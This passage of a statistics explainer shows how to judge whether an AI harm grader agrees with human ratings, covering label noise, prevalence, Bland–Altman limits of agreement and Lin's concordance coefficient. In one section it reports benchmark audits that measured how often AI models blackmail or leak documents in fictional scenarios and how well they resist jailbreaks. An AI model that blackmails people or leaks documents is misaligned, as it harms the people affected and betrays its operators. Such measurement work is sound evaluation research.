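Labels with random errors lower the correlation even if the sample has the right spread. Suppose each label R is the true harm T plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to both T and P. The covariance of P with R is then the same as with T, but R has a larger standard deviation. Psychologists define the reliability of the labels as the share of their variance that comes from true differences, here SD(T)² / SD(R)². Replacing SD(T) with SD(R) in the formula for r gives

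r(P, R) = r(P, T) × √reliability

If the labels have a reliability of 0.7, the invented grader's correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.95 × √0.7 ≈ 0.79. This effect is called attenuation, and Charles Spearman's 1904 correction for it divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. If the proxy's scores vary when the grader runs twice on the same answer, the formula can include their reliability in the same way. But correcting for that noise would overstate how well the existing scores work, because the noise is part of the proxy.

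Averaging several labels per case reduces the problem. If three raters make independent errors, the reliability of their average is 3 × 0.7 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.875, and the grader's observed correlation rises to 0.89.

Label noise lowers a correlation more when the cases cover a narrow range of harm. A reliability of 0.7 in the full population means the label errors have a standard deviation of about 13. In the sample where harm has a standard deviation of only 5, the same errors reduce the reliability to 0.13. The observed correlation is then 0.60 × √0.13 = 0.21, although the grader's true correlation in the population is 0.95. Someone who borrows a reliability figure from a study with more varied cases will correct far too little for label noise.

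Contreras estimated the reliability of his averaged human ratings by comparing random halves of each model's ratings. The reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 depending on the trait. He mainly wanted to know how the human ratings related to the models' descriptions of themselves in a questionnaire. At these reliabilities, even a perfect questionnaire could reach a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78 with the human ratings.

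For verbosity, correcting for noise in the human ratings raises the observed correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. The corrected value is uncertain because, with only 25 models, the 95% interval for the 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and the correction divides by a number below 1, which enlarges the uncertainty along with the estimate. For guardedness, the trait with the most reliable human ratings, the correlation was −0.14 before correction and −0.18 after. Noisy labels can hide a good proxy, but they don't explain the negative correlation for guardedness.

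Split halves reveal only errors that differ between ratings, so the correction does nothing about mistakes that all the raters share.

### Averaging and pooling

Researchers who compare models or systems often average each one's scores before calculating the correlation. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) calls this the system-level method. The summary-level method correlates the scores of all systems on each source text, then averages the correlations across texts. The two methods measure different things, and the system-level method usually gives the higher figure.

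Averaging scores by model can raise the correlation considerably. Suppose the noisier grader, whose correlation for single answers is 0.60, scores 100 answers from each of 25 models. Suppose also that the models' underlying average harm has a standard deviation of 5, while harm over all answers still has a standard deviation of 20. Averaging reduces the random error from 16 to 1.6, and the correlation between the models' average scores and their average harm is about 0.90. This figure is relevant to choosing between models but would badly mislead someone who wants to block individual answers. In Contreras's study, the correlations between human and panel ratings of the same 300 answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for single answers and from 0.38 to 0.78 for model averages.

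Averaging removes only independent errors. If a grader consistently underrates the harm in one model's answers because they sound polite, averaging over more of that model's answers will not correct the error.

Pooling different groups of cases into one correlation can hide whether a grader fails within the groups or between them. In one hypothetical sample, harm has an overall standard deviation of 20. Half the cases concern weapons, with a mean harm of 55, and half concern gossip, with a mean of 25. One grader's scores depend only on the topic, averaging 18 points higher for weapons, plus its usual random error. Its correlation with harm is 0 within each topic but 0.69 over the whole sample. A second sample is half in English and half in Welsh, with the same distribution of harm in both. Another grader follows the original rule but scores every Welsh answer 24 points too low. Its correlation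 is 0.95 within each language but also 0.69 overall. The first grader needs replacing, while adding 24 points to the Welsh scores would repair the second.

The correlation can differ just as much between real groups of cases. Dai, Karimi and Fang cite an evaluation in which automatic measures of a summary's accuracy had rank correlations with human judgment of 0.45 to 0.59 on news, but −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. A single correlation calculated across both domains would not accurately describe either one.

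*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found similar differences between developers. Part of the audit correlated models' results on two knowledge tests with two safety measures: how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking documents in fictional scenarios, and how well it resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals).

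| Developer | Knowledge and resisting jailbreaks (rho) | Knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks (rho) | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| All models, 12 developers | 0.34 | −0.16 | 40 or 41 |

These figures relate capability to safety, not a proxy to its outcome, but they would matter to anyone using capability as an easily measured sign of safety. The pooled correlations suggest weak relationships, while those for single developers range from −1.00 to 0.80. With so few models per developer, much of this variation could be chance. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect reversal like Mistral's would occur one time in 24 if the two measures were unrelated.

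The audit also shows that correlations from small samples can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, the rank correlation between a model's ability to recognise harmless agent behaviour and its reluctance to carry out harmful tasks was −0.64, so the two benchmarks measuring these appeared to conflict. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative.

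A ceiling on scores can also lower a correlation. In a test with a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request and so tied for the top score. The test's rank correlation with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, was 0.50 after adjustment for knowledge. When scores were averaged over three jailbreak prompts, no model reached the ceiling, and the correlation rose to 0.72. The increase came from the change of prompts as well as the wider range of scores, since two of the three prompts gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.70 on their own.

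### Harm is rarer in use than in benchmarks

R-Judge, one of the audited benchmarks, asks a model to judge whether recorded agent behaviour is safe. Its creators labelled 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) unsafe. Harm is far less common in ordinary use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes its estimates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where self-harm accounts for 0.05% of queries and hate or toxicity for 0.14%.

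This difference changes the correlation between a score and a yes-or-no label. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 among harmful cases and among harmless ones, and that harmful cases score 2 points higher on average. If a share π of the cases is harmful, the difference between the groups contributes 4π(1 − π) to the variance of the scores, and

r = √(4π(1 − π) / (1 + 4π(1 − π)))

When 52.7% of the cases are harmful, as in R-Judge, r is 0.71. When only 0.14% are harmful, r falls to 0.07, even though the scores separate harmful from harmless cases equally well. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.92 both times, because it compares pairs of one harmful and one harmless case and so doesn't depend on the share of cases that are harmful.

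Other summary figures depend on prevalence too. R-Judge's main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. At prevalence π, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), which is 0.69 on this benchmark but would be 0.003 at a prevalence of 0.14%. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored below 0.69 on the benchmark, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

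Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how common that type of request is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 95.1% of its hate and toxicity requests. Multiplying the remaining 2.2% and 4.9% by each category's prevalence in WildChat gives about 1 and 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries. The refusal rates are similar, but the expected exposure differs by a factor of about six. The calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, which may not be true.

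Safety teams cannot avoid enriched samples altogether, because a random sample of 10,000 queries would contain only about five on self-harm, too few for validation. But a team that records how it chose its cases can weight them back to their real proportions. If it labels every flagged query and one in a hundred of the others, it counts each of those others 100 times when computing the correlation. The estimate then describes the population but is less precise. Each harmful query found among the unflagged ones represents a hundred missed ones, so whether the sample happens to include one can change the result considerably.

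## Paired-measurement studies: the limits of agreement

A validation study can avoid much of this dependence on the choice of cases by analysing the differences between proxy and reference, in the units of the scores. Bland and Altman made this the standard way to compare medical instruments. Their method estimates the range in which the difference between two measurements of the same case is likely to fall, which they called the limits of agreement.

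### Where the method came from

In *Agreed Statistics* (2012), Bland and Altman recall that they came across the problem separately around 1978. A cardiologist showed Bland a published comparison of two ways to measure stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. The researchers had taken several pairs of readings from each of 20 patients and calculated a correlation for each patient. Only one of the 20 correlations was statistically significant, so they concluded that the methods did not agree. But if a patient's stroke volume stays constant, the correlation reflects only the random errors of the two methods. Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20, however well the methods agree. Altman had seen the reverse in a study of leg measurements. Even for the least reliable measurement, two observers' results had a correlation of 0.99, because people's legs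 differ so much in size.

Altman and Bland published their criticism in 1983 in *The Statistician*. They also rejected two other common analyses, which tested whether a regression slope was 1 and whether the mean difference was 0. An imprecise instrument is more likely to pass a test of the mean difference, because random error makes a difference harder to detect. Medical researchers kept using correlation, so colleagues urged Altman and Bland to write a version for doctors, which *The Lancet* published in 1986.

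In that paper, Bland and Altman gave examples of high correlations that don't guarantee close agreement. Two methods of estimating a baby's gestational age had a correlation of 0.85, yet babies at 35 weeks by one method were anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other. In another study, two kinds of lung-function meter had a correlation of 0.992. The researchers then connected the meters so that both measured the same breath, and reported a "material improvement" to 0.996. If 0.992 can be materially improved, the invented harm grader's 0.95 is not obviously high. A significance test doesn't help either, because it only tests whether the two instruments are related, and it would be very surprising if instruments built to measure the same thing were not.

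### The peak-flow data, step by step

The main example in the 1986 paper is peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out, in litres per minute (l/min). Bland measured 17 colleagues and relatives twice with a full-sized meter and twice with a mini meter. He chose people with a wide range of values to demonstrate the method rather than judge the meters. The table shows the first readings for six of them.

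| Person | Large meter | Mini meter | Mean of the two | Large minus mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 178 | 259 | 218.5 | −81 |
| 13 | 267 | 260 | 263.5 | +7 |
| 16 | 423 | 350 | 386.5 | +73 |
| 8 | 442 | 380 | 411 | +62 |
| 14 | 478 | 477 | 477.5 | +1 |
| 9 | 650 | 658 | 654 | −8 |

Across all 17 people, r is 0.94. It drops to 0.88 for those below 500 l/min and 0.90 for those above, because each group covers a narrower range of values.

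Bland and Altman's method starts by subtracting one reading from the other for each person and plotting the difference against the mean of the two readings. On an ordinary scatter plot the points crowd around the diagonal and look close together. The new plot makes the gaps visible and shows whether they change with the size of the reading. Here they found no obvious change, so they could summarize the differences by their mean, d, which estimates the bias, and their standard deviation, s. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should lie between the limits of agreement:

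d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s

The readings themselves don't have to be normally distributed. For the two meters, d is −2.1 l/min and s is 38.8 l/min. Bland and Altman rounded 1.96 to 2, which gives limits of −79.7 and 75.5 l/min. So for most people, the mini meter could read anywhere from about 76 l/min below the large meter to 80 l/min above it.

With only 17 people, these limits are rough estimates. The standard error of d is s/√n, or 9.4. The standard error of each limit is about √(3s²/n), or 16.3, because the variance of d contributes s²/n and the variance of 2s contributes 2s²/n. Multiplying these standard errors by 2.12, the t value for a sample of 17, gives the margins for 95% confidence intervals.

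| Quantity | Estimate (l/min) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −2.1 | −22.0 to 17.8 |
| Lower limit | −79.7 | −114.3 to −45.1 |
| Upper limit | 75.5 | 40.9 to 110.1 |

The final step is to compare the limits with a tolerance, the largest difference that would cause no trouble in practice. Ideally, researchers choose it before the study. Bland and Altman suggested that a doctor could safely swap the meters if they were unlikely to differ by more than, for example, 10 l/min. Twelve of the 17 people had a larger difference than that. Even at the most favourable ends of their confidence intervals, the limits would be −45 and 41, so the meters fail. With a tolerance of 100 l/min, the estimated limits would pass, but their confidence intervals would extend beyond the tolerance, and only a larger study could show whether the meters agree closely enough. A test of the mean difference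 would have found no significant difference in either case, because the confidence interval for the bias includes 0.

Researchers often report the limits of agreement without confidence intervals, which Bland and Altman call a great pity. *The Lancet* cut the paragraph on these intervals from their 1986 paper, but restored it when Bland insisted it was important.

### Limits for the invented harm grader

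For the invented harm grader, the difference P − T equals 5 − 0.4T plus the random error. Its mean is 5 − 0.4 × 40 = −11. Its variance is 0.4² × 20² + 4² = 80, so its standard deviation is 8.94. The limits of agreement are −11 ± 1.96 × 8.94, or about −28.5 to 6.5. So a grader with a correlation of 0.95 may understate the harm of an answer by 28 points or overstate it by 6. In a study of 100 answers, each limit would have a confidence interval of about ±3 points. Narrowing this to ±1 point would take about 920 answers.

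Adding 11 points to every score would remove the average bias and shift the limits to −17.5 and 17.5. But the method assumes that the bias and the scatter are the same at every level of harm, and this grader's bias changes with severity. The differences average +1 for answers with a true harm of 10 and −27 for answers with a true harm of 80. At a true harm of 80, 95% of the differences lie between about −35 and −19, so limits of −28.5 and 6.5 make the grader look better on severe answers than it is. The differences would slope clearly downward on the plot, and the team could then use logarithms or a regression line to calculate limits that change with severity.

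Because of the proportional bias, the limits also depend on the validation sample. In the sample where true harm has a standard deviation of only 5, they are −19.8 and −2.2. If the grader had only a constant bias and the same random error, the limits would be equally far apart in every sample.

### A reference that does not agree with itself

Two measurements cannot agree more closely than their own random errors allow. Repeatability is how closely a method reproduces its own result on the same case. To estimate it, Bland and Altman took the difference between each person's two readings on the same meter, squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root. Twice this value is the repeatability coefficient, and about 95% of repeated readings should differ by less than the coefficient. The coefficient was 43.2 l/min for the large meter and 56.4 for the mini meter. One person, whose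 two mini-meter readings were 364 and 460, accounts for more than two thirds of the mini meter's sum of squared differences. Without that person, its coefficient would be about 33.

Poor repeatability explains only part of the disagreement between the meters. The standard deviation of the repeated differences was 21.6 l/min for the large meter and 28.2 for the mini meter. If these random errors were the only problem, the standard deviation of the differences between meters would be √(21.6²/2 + 28.2²/2) = 25 l/min, well below the observed 38.8. The second readings help explain some of the rest. Person 15 scored 178 and 165 on the large meter but 259 and 268 on the mini meter, a large gap both times. Person 16 had a gap of 73 on the first readings, but the second readings were 372 and 370. With one reading per meter, nobody could tell these two cases apart. Brousseau et al. (2026), who reviewed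 methods for analysing repeated measurements, note that in any comparison study without repeats, poor repeatability looks just like disagreement between methods.

Human ratings of harm can be noisier than the grader they are compared with. Suppose the ratings are right on average but have a random error with a standard deviation of 10. A perfect grader, whose scores always equal true harm, would still have limits of agreement of −19.6 and 19.6 against these ratings. That range is wider than the invented grader's range against true harm. Against the same ratings, the invented grader would have limits of −37.3 and 15.3, and a team that didn't know how noisy the ratings were might attribute all of the disagreement to the grader.

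To find out, the team could have each person rate the same answers twice. Two ratings by the same person would differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 10 = 28 points in 95% of cases, if the rater doesn't remember the earlier score. Bland and Altman warn that repeated readings are useless for this purpose if the first influences the second.

Averaging repeated readings removes some of the random error, so limits calculated from averages are too narrow for single readings. In the peak-flow study, the differences between each person's two averages had a standard deviation of 33.2 l/min. Bland and Altman corrected for the averaging by adding back a quarter of the variance of the repeated differences for each meter:

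√(33.2² + 21.6²/4 + 28.2²/4) = 37.7

This is close to the 38.8 from single readings.

### Several outputs for each prompt

The calculations above treat every pair of measurements as independent, but a team testing a harm grader may collect 50 outputs for each of 20 prompts. If the grader misjudges one answer about a poison, it will probably misjudge the other 49 as well, so the 1,000 pairs contain much less information than 1,000 pairs from unrelated answers would.

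Medical studies often take several pairs of measurements from each person. Bland and Altman (2007), in *Agreement between methods of measurement with multiple observations per individual*, mention a comparison of heart monitors with 2,390 observations from seven patients. They worked through a smaller example, with 60 pairs of measurements of heart function from 12 people. To account for the repeated pairs, they split the variance of the differences into the variance within people, which was 0.171, and the variance between people's typical differences, which was 0.811 after they allowed for the number of pairs from each person. The sum, 0.981, is the variance of the difference for a single pair from a new person. With a bias of 0.60, the limits of agreement are −1.34 and 2.54. Treating the 60 pairs as if they came from 60 people gives −1.28 and 2.49, which is slightly too narrow.

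The mistake affects the confidence intervals far more. With these variances, the standard error of the bias is about 0.27, but a calculation that ignores who the pairs came from gives 0.12. The gap would be larger for the team with 20 prompts. Suppose that all outputs for a prompt are equally harmful, so that the invented grader's differences have a variance of 64 between prompts and 16 within them. Treating the 1,000 pairs as independent would give a standard deviation of about 8.8 instead of 8.9 for the differences, but a margin of error of about half a point instead of almost 4 points for the bias. The team would need more prompts to reduce the correct margin, because more outputs for the same prompts would barely change it.

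Averaging the outputs for each prompt is a solution only if the team will also use averages in practice. In this example, averaging would lower the standard deviation of the differences to 8.0, which understates how much the differences vary for single outputs.

The right correction depends on what is repeated. If the outputs for a prompt differ in harm, each score has to stay paired with the human rating of the same output, as in the calculation for the 12 people. If the grader and the raters score one unchanging output several times, no score belongs with any particular rating, and the correction uses the random error of each method separately. Both corrections assume that errors within a group are independent. That is doubtful for successive turns of a conversation, and Bland and Altman found it doubtful for heart measurements taken from patients during surgery.

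Brousseau et al. found 32 statistical methods for repeated measurements in 29 publications, and recommend limits of agreement that adjust for the repeats. In ten of the publications, whether two instruments were judged to agree depended on the method of analysis. When the limits of agreement and an alternative method led to different conclusions, the limits were nearly always stricter.

### The dispute over what to plot

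Bland and Altman intended the plot of differences against means only as a check on the assumptions, but they say it has caused more arguments than anything else they have written. Many people think the horizontal axis should show the reference measurement instead of the mean. The choice does not affect the mean difference or the standard limits of agreement, but it affects the slope, which is supposed to reveal proportional bias.

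Let P be the proxy and R the reference. Plotting the difference P − R against R can mislead because their covariance is cov(P, R) − SD(R)², which is negative whenever P and R have equal standard deviations and their correlation r is below 1. The differences then appear to fall as the reference rises, even if the proxy has no proportional bias. Plotting the differences against the mean of P and R avoids this problem because the covariance is then half of SD(P)² − SD(R)², which is zero when the standard deviations are equal.

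Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, compared 200 pairs of blood pressure readings from the finger and the arm. The differences (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the standard arm reading, +0.44 with the finger reading and +0.17 with the average of the two. The same differences therefore appear to shrink or grow as blood pressure rises, depending on what they are plotted against.

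Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, argued for plotting the differences against X when X is a reference method. The best evidence for this view comes from Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when…*. They simulated a nearly exact reference and a new method that read 7 + 0.75 × the true value, plus a lot of random error. The new method read about 1 point too high at the bottom of the range and 5.5 too low at the top. The differences showed almost no slope when plotted against the mean of the two methods. A regression of the new method on the reference gave a multiplier of 0.79, with a confidence interval that included the true 0.75.

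The slope vanished because the extra noise happened to raise the new method's variance to match the reference's. The same is true of the noisier harm grader, whose random error is 16. Taffé and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on a phone app that estimates calories from photographs. The app appeared to have almost no bias in the plot against the mean, but it overestimated meals below about 200 kilocalories and underestimated larger ones when compared with a dietician who weighed the food.

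Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, argued that researchers should use regression instead of the Bland–Altman plot. He simulated a manufacturer that calibrates an instrument by fitting the line that best predicts a trusted measurement, and a researcher who then checks the instrument on new people. A regression of the trusted measurement on the instrument's readings correctly gave a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The Bland–Altman plot showed a slope that a user would mistake for proportional bias. Cesana and Antonelli (2023), in *Bland and Altman agreement method*, replied that Hopkins had calibrated the instrument the wrong way. His fitted line gave readings with a variance of 134, compared with 178 for the trusted measurement. Cesana and Antonelli would have used Deming regression, which allows for random error in both measurements.

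Hopkins and his critics mean different things by bias. Suppose a team calibrates the noisier grader by regression, replacing each score P with 22.6 + 0.6P. If harm and error are normally distributed, answers with a new score of 60 have an average harm of 60, so the scores are unbiased in Hopkins's sense. But answers with a true harm of 80 average a new score of only 54, and the slope on the Bland–Altman plot reflects this real shortfall. Hopkins's regression is right for estimating harm from a score, but "no bias" would mislead a team that wants to know how the grader scores the most harmful answers.

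The next table gives the slope of the differences for three graders, first with true harm as the reference and then with human ratings whose random error has a standard deviation of 10. A slope of −0.40 means the score falls another 0.4 points short of the reference for each additional point on the horizontal axis.

| Grader | Actual slope | True harm: plotted against mean | True harm: plotted against reference | Ratings: plotted against mean | Ratings: plotted against reference |
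|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.40 | −0.46 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| Noisier (random error of 16) | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.20 |

Krouwer's plot always gives the right slope when the reference is accurate, unlike the plot against the mean. Neither plot is reliable when the ratings are noisy. Even a perfect grader then appears to understate severe harm, because a rating that is too high by chance moves a point to the right and lowers the difference.

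Taffé and colleagues suggest trusting the regression on the reference only if the variance of the true values is at least 100 times that of the reference's errors. The ratio for these human ratings is 4. When neither simple analysis is safe, they recommend repeating measurements with at least one of the methods to separate random error from bias. Bland and Altman had also recommended measuring every case at least twice with each method.

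### How much disagreement is tolerable

The limits of agreement show how large the differences are likely to be, but not whether differences of that size are acceptable. Bland explains in *Is there an acceptable value for the limits of agreement or the repeatability?* that no universal standard is possible. The limits are in the units of the measurement, so switching from centimetres to millimetres multiplies them by 10. The same instrument may also be good enough for one purpose but not for another. For example, a harm grader may be accurate enough to track average harm but not to decide which individual answers to block.

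The tolerance need not be symmetrical. A team might accept errors of +15 but not −5, because overstating harm might block a useful answer about medication, while understating it might let through instructions for a poison.

The limits of agreement are calculated so that about 95% of the differences fall between them, so a plot with most points inside the limits is not evidence of agreement. If a grader scores a million answers, about 50,000 of the differences will fall outside the limits, and the limits don't show how far outside. A single answer that the grader underrates by 70 points could matter more than all the errors inside the limits, so a safety team also has to read the answers with the largest differences.

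## Agreement in one number: Lin's concordance coefficient and its relatives

Limits of agreement are in the units of the scores, so they don't help compare a grader that scores from 0 to 100 with one that scores from 1 to 5. Lin (1989) proposed a unitless coefficient in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*. Like r, it runs from −1 to 1, but it reaches 1 only if every proxy score equals the value it is meant to match.

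### From squared distance to a coefficient

Plot each case with its true outcome T on the horizontal axis and its proxy score P on the vertical axis. If the two agree perfectly, every point lies on the line of equality, which rises at 45 degrees through the origin. A point's squared distance from this line is half of (P − T)², so the mean squared difference between P and T measures how far the cases are from agreement. As shown earlier, it equals

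(mean P − mean T)² + var P + var T − 2cov(P, T)

This quantity has no upper limit, and its size depends on the units. Lin divided it by the value it would have if P and T kept their means and variances but had no correlation, which removes the covariance term. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives the concordance coefficient:

ρc = 2cov(P, T) / (var P + var T + (mean P − mean T)²)

The invented harm grader has a mean squared difference of 201. Shuffling its scores among the answers would raise this to 160 + 400 + 121 = 681. The grader's squared error is therefore about 30% of what shuffled scores would produce, and the coefficient is 1 − 201/681 = 0.705.

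The coefficient is also the product of r and a correction factor, C_b:

C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is SD(P)/SD(T), and u is the difference in means divided by √(SD(P) × SD(T)). The scale term, v + 1/v, is smallest, at 2, when the standard deviations are equal, and it penalizes a proxy with half the spread of T as much as one with double. The location term, u², penalizes the mean bias. For the invented grader, v is 0.632, so the scale term is 2.214, and u² is 0.478. C_b is therefore 2/2.692 = 0.743, and multiplying it by the correlation of 0.949 gives a concordance coefficient of 0.705. Adding 11 points to each of the grader's scores would reduce the location term to zero and raise the coefficient to 0.857.

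C_b is never above 1, so Lin's coefficient cannot be further from zero than r. *Assessing Individual Agreement*, by Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber, compares blood pressure readings from two human observers and an automatic machine. The observers had a coefficient of 0.97 with each other, but the first observer had only 0.70 with the machine, which read about 16 points higher on average. For that observer and the machine, the reported variances imply an r of about 0.79 and a C_b of about 0.89. Subtracting the machine's bias would raise their coefficient only to about 0.79, because the rest of the disagreement is scatter.

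### Confidence intervals and McBride's labels

Sample values of the coefficient have a skewed distribution when the true value is close to 1. Lin therefore calculated confidence intervals on a transformed scale,

z = ½ ln((1 + ρc) / (1 − ρc))

where the distribution is closer to normal, and checked the method with a simulation of 5,000 runs. NCSS's *Lin's Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, a software manual, gives the variance of z for n independent pairs as 1/(n − 2) times

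(1 − r²)ρc² / ((1 − ρc²)r²) + 2ρc³(1 − ρc)u² / (r(1 − ρc²)²) − ρc⁴u⁴ / (2r²(1 − ρc²)²)

For the invented grader and 100 answers, z is 0.877 and its standard error, the square root of this variance, is 0.064. The values 1.96 standard errors below and above z are 0.752 and 1.002. Transforming them back gives a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.76 for the coefficient.

The formula assumes normally distributed data. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (Vallejos, 2026) urges caution with the intervals when measurement errors are not normal or their size varies with the level measured. Repeated measurements of the same cases also make the simple interval too narrow. *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data* (Parker, Scott and colleagues, 2020) compared a chest band with a trusted device for measuring breathing rate in 21 patients with lung disease. Treating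 all the readings as independent gave a coefficient of 0.72, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.76. A model that allowed for repeated readings gave 0.68, with a wider interval of 0.60 to 0.72.

Many researchers describe the result with these labels:

| Lin's coefficient | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | Poor |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | Moderate |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | Substantial |
| Above 0.99 | Almost perfect |

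MedCalc's *Concordance correlation coefficient*, another software manual, traces the scale to a 2005 client report, titled as a proposal, that McBride wrote for NIWA, New Zealand's water and atmosphere research institute. McBride's criteria are much stricter than the standards used in some other fields. Parker and colleagues say 0.68 might be acceptable if investigators had agreed on it beforehand, but McBride labels it "poor".

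The labels don't depend on the consequences of an error. epiR's *Concordance correlation coefficient* includes as sample data the 17 pairs of peak-flow readings from Bland and Altman's 1986 paper. The coefficient for these pairs is 0.94, the same as r to two decimal places. That counts as "moderate" agreement, although most of the pairs differed by more than the 10 l/min that Bland and Altman offered as a tolerance. The meters had almost no average bias and nearly equal spreads, so C_b was close to 1 and Lin's coefficient added nothing to r. With only 17 people, the 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 0.98, which covers three of the four labels.

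### A wider sample raises the coefficient

The main objection to Lin's coefficient is that it depends on how much the cases vary, as r does. The next table applies the rule P = 5 + 0.6T + error to samples that all have a mean harm of 40 and therefore a mean bias of −11. The last column assumes that harm and error are normally distributed.

| SD of true harm | r | C_b | Lin's coefficient | Scores within 15 points of true harm |
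|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 60% |

As the sample widens, fewer scores are close to the truth, yet the coefficient more than quadruples. In this example, the coefficient is even more sensitive to spread than r is, because a bias of 11 points is large compared with a standard deviation of 5 but small compared with one of 30.

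Barnhart and colleagues give a formula for the simple case in which two methods have equal variances:

ρc = dρ / (d + (difference in means)² / (2σ²) + 1)

Here σ² is the variance of each method's random error, d is the variance between cases divided by σ², and ρ is the correlation between the two methods' error-free values. As the variance between cases increases and everything else stays fixed, the coefficient approaches ρ, however large the bias and random error are.

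Defenders of the coefficient can answer that a relative measure should behave this way. *Statistical Tools for Measuring Agreement* (Lin, Hedayat and Wu, 2012) divides agreement statistics into scaled ones, which are relative to the variation between samples, and unscaled ones, which are independent of it. An error of 10 points matters little to someone sorting recipes from bomb-making instructions, but it can ruin a comparison of two nearly harmless answers. Parker and colleagues report the view that Lin's coefficient measures how well a method distinguishes cases rather than how well it agrees. On this view, a team can use the coefficient if its validation sample varies as much as the cases it will meet in practice. The team still cannot use coefficients from different samples to compare two graders, or treat 0.90 as a pass mark for every sample.

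Barnhart and colleagues proposed a replacement, the coefficient of individual agreement. It divides the mean squared difference between repeated readings by one method by the mean squared difference between readings by different methods. A value near 1 means that switching methods adds little to the disagreement between repeated readings. Barnhart's group suggests 0.8 as a minimum.

This coefficient removes most of the dependence on spread but adds a dependence on noise. In one example, doctors measured the narrowing of neck arteries with two kinds of magnetic resonance scan and with a conventional angiogram (an X-ray using injected dye). The coefficient was 0.74 when disagreement was judged against the repeat errors of all three methods, but only 0.17 when it was judged against the angiogram's alone, because the angiogram's repeat variance was less than a sixth of either scan's. A harm grader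 could likewise score well on this measure because the human raters were careless.

### Measures in the units of the scores

The last column of the table above shows a simpler alternative, the share of cases within a tolerance, which statisticians call the coverage probability. For the total deviation index, the team instead chooses a share, such as 95%, and finds the tolerance that contains that share of cases. In the full population, 95% of the invented grader's scores lie within about 26 points of true harm.

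Parker and colleagues calculated both for the chest band. They considered differences of up to 5 breaths per minute unimportant and wanted 95% of differences to fall within that limit. Only 63% did, and including 95% would have required a limit of 10.9 breaths per minute. These figures show the failure more clearly than the concordance coefficient of 0.68. The patients had done eleven activities, from sitting to walking on a treadmill, and Parker and colleagues suggest that the large variation between patients and activities inflated the coefficient.

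Parker and colleagues recommend reporting coverage probability with a graph of the raw data. Coverage probability alone does not show whether the scores are too high or too low, and it counts a miss of 16 points the same as a miss of 60. It also requires researchers to choose a tolerance, which the concordance coefficient does not. For a safety proxy, having to choose a tolerance is an advantage, because a team that cannot say how much error is acceptable has no basis for accepting the grader.

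Unscaled measures also depend somewhat on the sample, as the fall in the invented grader's share from 81% to 60% shows. But unlike the rise in Lin's coefficient, this fall reflects a real increase in error.

### One value for different faults

Another objection is that graders with quite different problems can have the same coefficient. All the graders in this table score answers whose true harm has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20.

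| Grader | r | C_b | Lin's coefficient | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 201 |
| Always 18.3 points too low | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 335 |
| Moves every score 59% of the way towards 40 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 138 |
| Correct mean and SD, with random error | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 236 |

Adding 18.3 points would correct the grader that always scores too low, and stretching the scores would correct the compressed one, but neither would help the grader with random error. Lin and colleagues reply that researchers should report accuracy (C_b) and precision (r) separately. This identifies the grader with random error but doesn't distinguish the other two, which have the same r and the same C_b. To tell them apart, the team also needs u and v, which epiR prints alongside the coefficient.

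The table also shows that a lower squared error does not guarantee a higher coefficient. *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* (Pandit and Schuller, 2019) derives the range of coefficients possible for a given squared error. For a squared error of 201 and a true standard deviation of 20, the coefficient can be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.87. It is highest when the proxy exaggerates every case's distance from the mean and lowest when the proxy understates it.

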